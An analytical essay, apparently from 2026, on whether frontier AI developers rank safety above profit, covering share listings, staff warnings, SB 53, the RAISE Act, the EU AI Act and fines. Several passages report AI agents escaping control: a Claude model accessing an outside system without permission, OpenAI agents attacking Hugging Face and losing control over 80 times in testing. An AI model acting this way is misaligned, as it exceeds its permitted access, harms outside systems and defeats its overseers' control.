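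Anthropic does not necessarily put ethics first in everything. A company could refuse to compromise on surveillance and autonomous weapons but still weigh the speed of development against its commercial position, which would fit Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause.

### Selling shares during a safety crisis

Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, and OpenAI announced less than ten days later that it had filed too. In those days, both companies also published essays about AI that helps to build its successors, and both wanted the world to have a way to slow development. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how the plans to sell shares conflicted with the plans for slowing development in September.

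In one week, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had accessed an outside system without permission, and researchers linked OpenAI's agents to another cyberattack. The companies could sell their shares on schedule and say little, sell them on schedule and warn the public, or postpone the sale.

Economic reasons favoured a sale to pay for computing power, and probably a quiet one. The law favoured candour. John Coffee of Columbia Law School said in a second Hindustan Times article that a company limits its liability for securities fraud once regulators have signed off its account of the risks. Ethical reasons favoured warning the public and slowing down. Anthropic and then OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work with the same access as an employee, which is arguably voluntary, at least until people come to expect it.

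On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because the safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

OpenAI appeared to postpone a share sale for safety while Anthropic did not, but neither choice clearly shows how the company ranked safety against profit. OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so it may have lost nothing by waiting. Some sceptics also thought that both companies had financial reasons to wait, given the rising cost of computing power. As for Anthropic, selling shares doesn't make a model more dangerous, and the money can pay for safety work as well as for larger models. The danger is that new shareholders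 will press for growth, though the founders' votes protect the company from much of that pressure.

The call for a slower pace drew harsher suspicion than the share sales did. President Trump referred to "negative forces" behind the warnings. His former adviser David Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought a slowdown was important, they should slow down themselves. The second Hindustan Times article concluded that Amodei's proposals would hardly hurt Anthropic, because its models were already more than good enough for most business customers. A pause might help Anthropic if it also bound the makers of cheaper open-weight models.

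Those competitors were getting close. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called the timing "very suspicious", but she thinks the companies have real safety concerns alongside their "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also believes many of these views are sincere. He fears that governments will let the leading companies form a "safety cartel" that decides what counts as safe and who may compete.

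Amodei answered that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, and that the summer's attacks by rogue agents could foreshadow worse ones. He proposed regulation that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Until it arrives, he wants the companies to cooperate voluntarily, with a government waiver so that their talks don't break competition law. Someone worried about a cartel would expect that request, but a sincere company would also need the waiver, since rivals who agree to slow down together may otherwise be breaking the law.

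OpenAI's leaders had made similar statements before the crisis. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the model's launch on 3 September that safety "has to become our top priority". It also reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's statement that OpenAI must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it lacks confidence in safety. The company acted on these statements to some extent when it abandoned GPT-6.1 later that month.

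A company might support common rules either to burden rivals or to reduce danger, so the September statements aren't enough to tell which motive a company had. Steps that a company takes alone are better evidence. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next training run partly answers Sacks, because the company didn't wait for anyone else to agree. Support for a rule that burdened the leading companies more than their challengers, such as a limit on only the most capable models, would be even better evidence, because a leading company could hardly support such a rule to protect its lead.

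### Resignations and warnings from staff

Employees have less to gain than their companies from a reputation for caution, and some have made personal sacrifices to make their views public. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a launch date. Daniel Kokotajlo left because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter accusing the companies of putting products ahead of long-term safety and suppressing dissent.

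The warnings of September 2026 were broader. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared that the company and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist there, wrote that he saw more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. His colleague Drake Thomas said he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

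These statements are hard to dismiss as marketing, because many Anthropic staff stood to profit from the share sale and a public prediction of disaster weeks beforehand put that profit at risk. Thomas's offer was hypothetical, but Coxon did leave. The warnings are good evidence that some well-informed people were frightened.

Employees' objections are weaker evidence of how a company ranks its reasons. Coxon objected to what the whole industry was building, and he could have done so even if Anthropic had been the most careful developer. Leike and Saunders made claims about OpenAI's own priorities, and the reports that GPT-4o's testing was compressed support them. But even their accounts come from people who had lost an argument, and colleagues who thought the same decisions reasonable had no reason to resign or call a journalist.

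### Decisions that leave no record

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Three people talked to a reporter about GPT-4o's tests. A leak first revealed Mythos in March 2026. Anthropic mentioned its 24-hour review in a system card but could easily have left it out.

Nobody can use the known cases to work out how often developers put safety first, because some decisions never become public. Outsiders don't find out when a developer quietly drops a dangerous feature, or spends an extra month on tests without having announced a release date. The developer may prefer to stay silent, because an announcement would tell competitors what it had been working on. Outsiders also don't find out when a developer skips a test and no harm follows, and in that case the developer has a stronger reason to say nothing. Companies publicise their restraint and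 journalists look for haste, so the known cases reflect what each group wanted to tell.

People are also more likely to hear about a decision when its harm is visible. OpenAI explained the sycophantic update in detail because users noticed the flattery within days. If the flattery had been a little subtler, the company might have kept the update, and its testers' doubts would probably still be private.

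## What changes when a voluntary practice becomes law

Comparing a company's behavior before and after a new law takes effect is a test of its priorities. The ethical reasons for publishing a safety plan don't change when a law starts to require one. If a developer publishes its first plan only when the law takes effect, the legal requirement led it to publish after the ethical reasons had not been enough.

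Some earlier findings suggest that law can change how people rank their priorities. Defence managers, who work under detailed federal rules, put the law ahead of profit, and AI practitioners put privacy first, perhaps because of privacy law. These findings compare different groups, but the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 let researchers compare the same companies before and after a practice becomes law.

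### Three laws and their penalties

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

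According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An amendment cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

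| Law | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Mainly developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
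| RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In serious cases the AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. SB 53 includes no equivalent power. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned some releases and required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

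### Safety frameworks before and after the law

Publishing a safety framework began as a voluntary practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first ones to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept their promise.

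California's legislators knew that the leading developers already had frameworks. SB 53, in a passage quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), calls publishing them "an industry best practice" but finds that not all developers report consistently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised that developers whose model reports already contain the required facts would count as complying. Much of SB 53 therefore required Anthropic and OpenAI to keep doing what they already did. It required more of a company like xAI, which published its safety report for Grok 4 after a six-week delay. Such a delay could now bring a fine.

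*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments from one version to the next, looking for changes that mattered, such as a higher threshold or a "must" that became a "may". Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

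In the eight framework revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies failed to identify 64% of the changes clearly and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the many new commitments are counted too, that share falls to just under half, so the frameworks were not simply shrinking. But companies were less open about weakenings, failing to identify 70% of them clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

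SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The requirement does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The share of changes that companies failed to identify clearly was 60% in the three revisions before 2026 and 67% in the five after. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The two groups also contain different companies, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

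The coding adds some uncertainty because AI models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The models were versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies in the study. Agreement between their codings was good on whether a commitment had changed but weaker on whether the company had announced the change clearly.

Zhu found no explanation for any of xAI's revisions, including one in June 2026 that made 44 material changes. xAI may have published an explanation that Zhu missed. If it didn't, the lack of one is better evidence of how xAI ranks compliance than the averages are, because a short explanation takes little effort to write.

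Anthropic responded to the new laws by writing a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it moved its promises about security audits from the policy to the framework, but its account of the revision didn't connect the two. The framework includes a list of changes, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions. Having two documents may let a company make ambitious voluntary promises while keeping its legal ones narrow, but it also makes it harder to tell which promises a regulator could enforce.

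Under the EU's rules on training data, companies had a legal duty for a year before anyone could punish them for ignoring it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's approach in that year as very cooperative. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 of them went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

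Some of these companies may not have realised that the rules covered them. But the number suggests that a legal duty without a penalty works much like a pledge, and the audit of the White House commitments found that companies met only about half of what they had pledged. The AI Office also asked some of the most advanced developers about security and outside testing. If the Commission publishes their answers, they could show whether companies change their practices once fines are possible.

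### Who signed the European code

The AI Act's voluntary code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code gets a recognised way to show that it is complying with the Act. It also gets a simpler relationship with the regulator, the European Commission, which promises in its *General FAQ* to focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter has to demonstrate compliance in that area some other way.

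The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

Meta objected that the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). But in 2026 it signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which the European Commission also promoted as a way to reduce paperwork and legal uncertainty. Meta may have judged that the second code's benefits outweighed its burdens.

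xAI's choice fits its conduct in the United States. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, arguing that the data is "valuable precisely because" it is secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The two chapters that xAI rejected include the one on copyright, where the same secret is at stake. Its partial signature therefore suggests that it found safety rules easier to accept than rules that threatened a commercial asset. It doesn't show that xAI cared more about safety than Meta did, because both companies have to obey the Act's safety rules whether or not they sign.

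Signing the code is weak evidence of a company's ethics, because a company that cared only about profit would also sign if it expected following the code to cost less than proving compliance another way.

### Whether a fine is worth paying

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue can earn an extra $100 million by skipping a legally required safety step and releasing a model a week early. Assume the regulator has a 10% chance of catching the company and would impose the maximum fine if it did. The company and the probability are invented, but the maximum fines are real.

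| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine (10% chance) | Chance of a fine that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None, since even a certain fine is too small |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | None, since even a certain fine is too small |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $120 million | 8.3% |

California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations for its expected fine to match the gain from releasing early. The European fine is just large enough to make the company wait. If the Commission imposed half the maximum, the expected fine would fall to $60 million and the early release would be profitable.

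A developer that gives up $100 million to comply with SB 53 is therefore not doing it to avoid the fine. It may respect the law for its own sake, or it may fear bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter rules. Obeying the EU AI Act reveals less about a company's values, since a company that cared only about profit might obey it too.

The chance of enforcement is hard to estimate from California's record so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk, and that its framework required extra safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the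 safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It believed this model could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the reported claims came from older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the state about losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, that would be $200,000 per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to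 order changes to its practices, which could hurt the company far more.

Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta is OpenAI's opponent in court, and no judge has ruled on his claim. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that every major lab faces the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

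### When "voluntary" requests come from the government

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order discouraging states from regulating AI. A second order, in June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

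Even without a licensing law, the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline until 1 July. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes that ten days before the order, Anthropic had announced that it would offer Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

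Sharing a model with the government before release still counts as voluntary safety, because no statute requires it. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best models for 19 days has a strong economic reason to agree, so its cooperation is poor evidence that it would share the model if refusing carried no such risk. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6, though the company might have wanted them anyway as a precaution.

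The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has also put pressure on companies. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that the agency was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

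California's suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety. A company may be free to promise nothing, but if it does make a promise, regulators can treat a false statement about it as a legal violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer. SB 53 partly counters the second incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still write a vague one.

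### Fair competition or paperwork

Supporters argue that legal duties protect careful companies from rivals who would undercut them. Gan's model of a race supports this, since in the model one lab slowing down alone achieves far less than a common rule would.

OpenAI's reversal on SB 53 fits the argument. It lobbied against the bill in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models during development and secure them better. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted to raise standards across the industry. OpenAI was already paying for such measures, so a legal requirement would have cost it less than it would have cost competitors that had not started.

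Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the proposal could become a "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had told the governor in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but young ones often can't. This is less of a concern as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

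SB 53 currently does little to prevent undercutting, because it sets no minimum standard for a developer's plan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summed up the law as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but not to show that their safeguards work.

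Critics fear that legal duties replace judgement with paperwork. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, was partly about what a sentence in OpenAI's framework meant, though it mattered more whether the model needed the safeguards. A law that punishes companies for breaking commitments also gives them a reason to make vague ones. Zhu found that companies often removed numbers from their thresholds when revising them. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold that gave doubling the pace of AI progress as an example. The company replaced it with one that mentioned only substantial acceleration, and described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu doesn't show that the law caused these changes, and a company may drop a number because it proved hard to measure.

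There is little sign so far that the leading developers are doing only the legal minimum, which the critics also expect of companies. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies, and Anthropic postponed a training run, none of which the law required. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but the reasons it gave concerned its competitors. The companies that did least before the law are the most likely to stop at the minimum, and less is known about them.

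### Companies that anticipate or shape the law

Comparing companies' conduct before and after a law takes effect works best when the law surprises them, but companies knew these laws were coming. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months before it took effect. xAI published a safety report for Grok 4.1 that November. It may have been preparing for the law or trying to avoid the kind of criticism Grok 4 had received. If it was preparing for the law, a comparison that uses January 2026 as the dividing line would count the report as voluntary even though the law prompted it. Five American developers also improved their frameworks as deadlines approached, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

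Companies also influence what the law requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after technology companies objected. If a law requires little more than companies already do, compliance will be high and practice will change little, whatever the companies' priorities are.

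Other events changed companies' behaviour at the same time. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in the summer of 2026, just as the EU gained its power to impose fines and shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can tell from the dates alone how much of the change was due to the law.

A better test would be a duty that most developers don't already meet and would find expensive, such as compulsory audits by outsiders who can publish their findings. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, predicted that audits could return to California's agenda under its next governor. If audits became law, researchers could learn more from companies that don't already let assessors publish freely, because those that do would have little to change.
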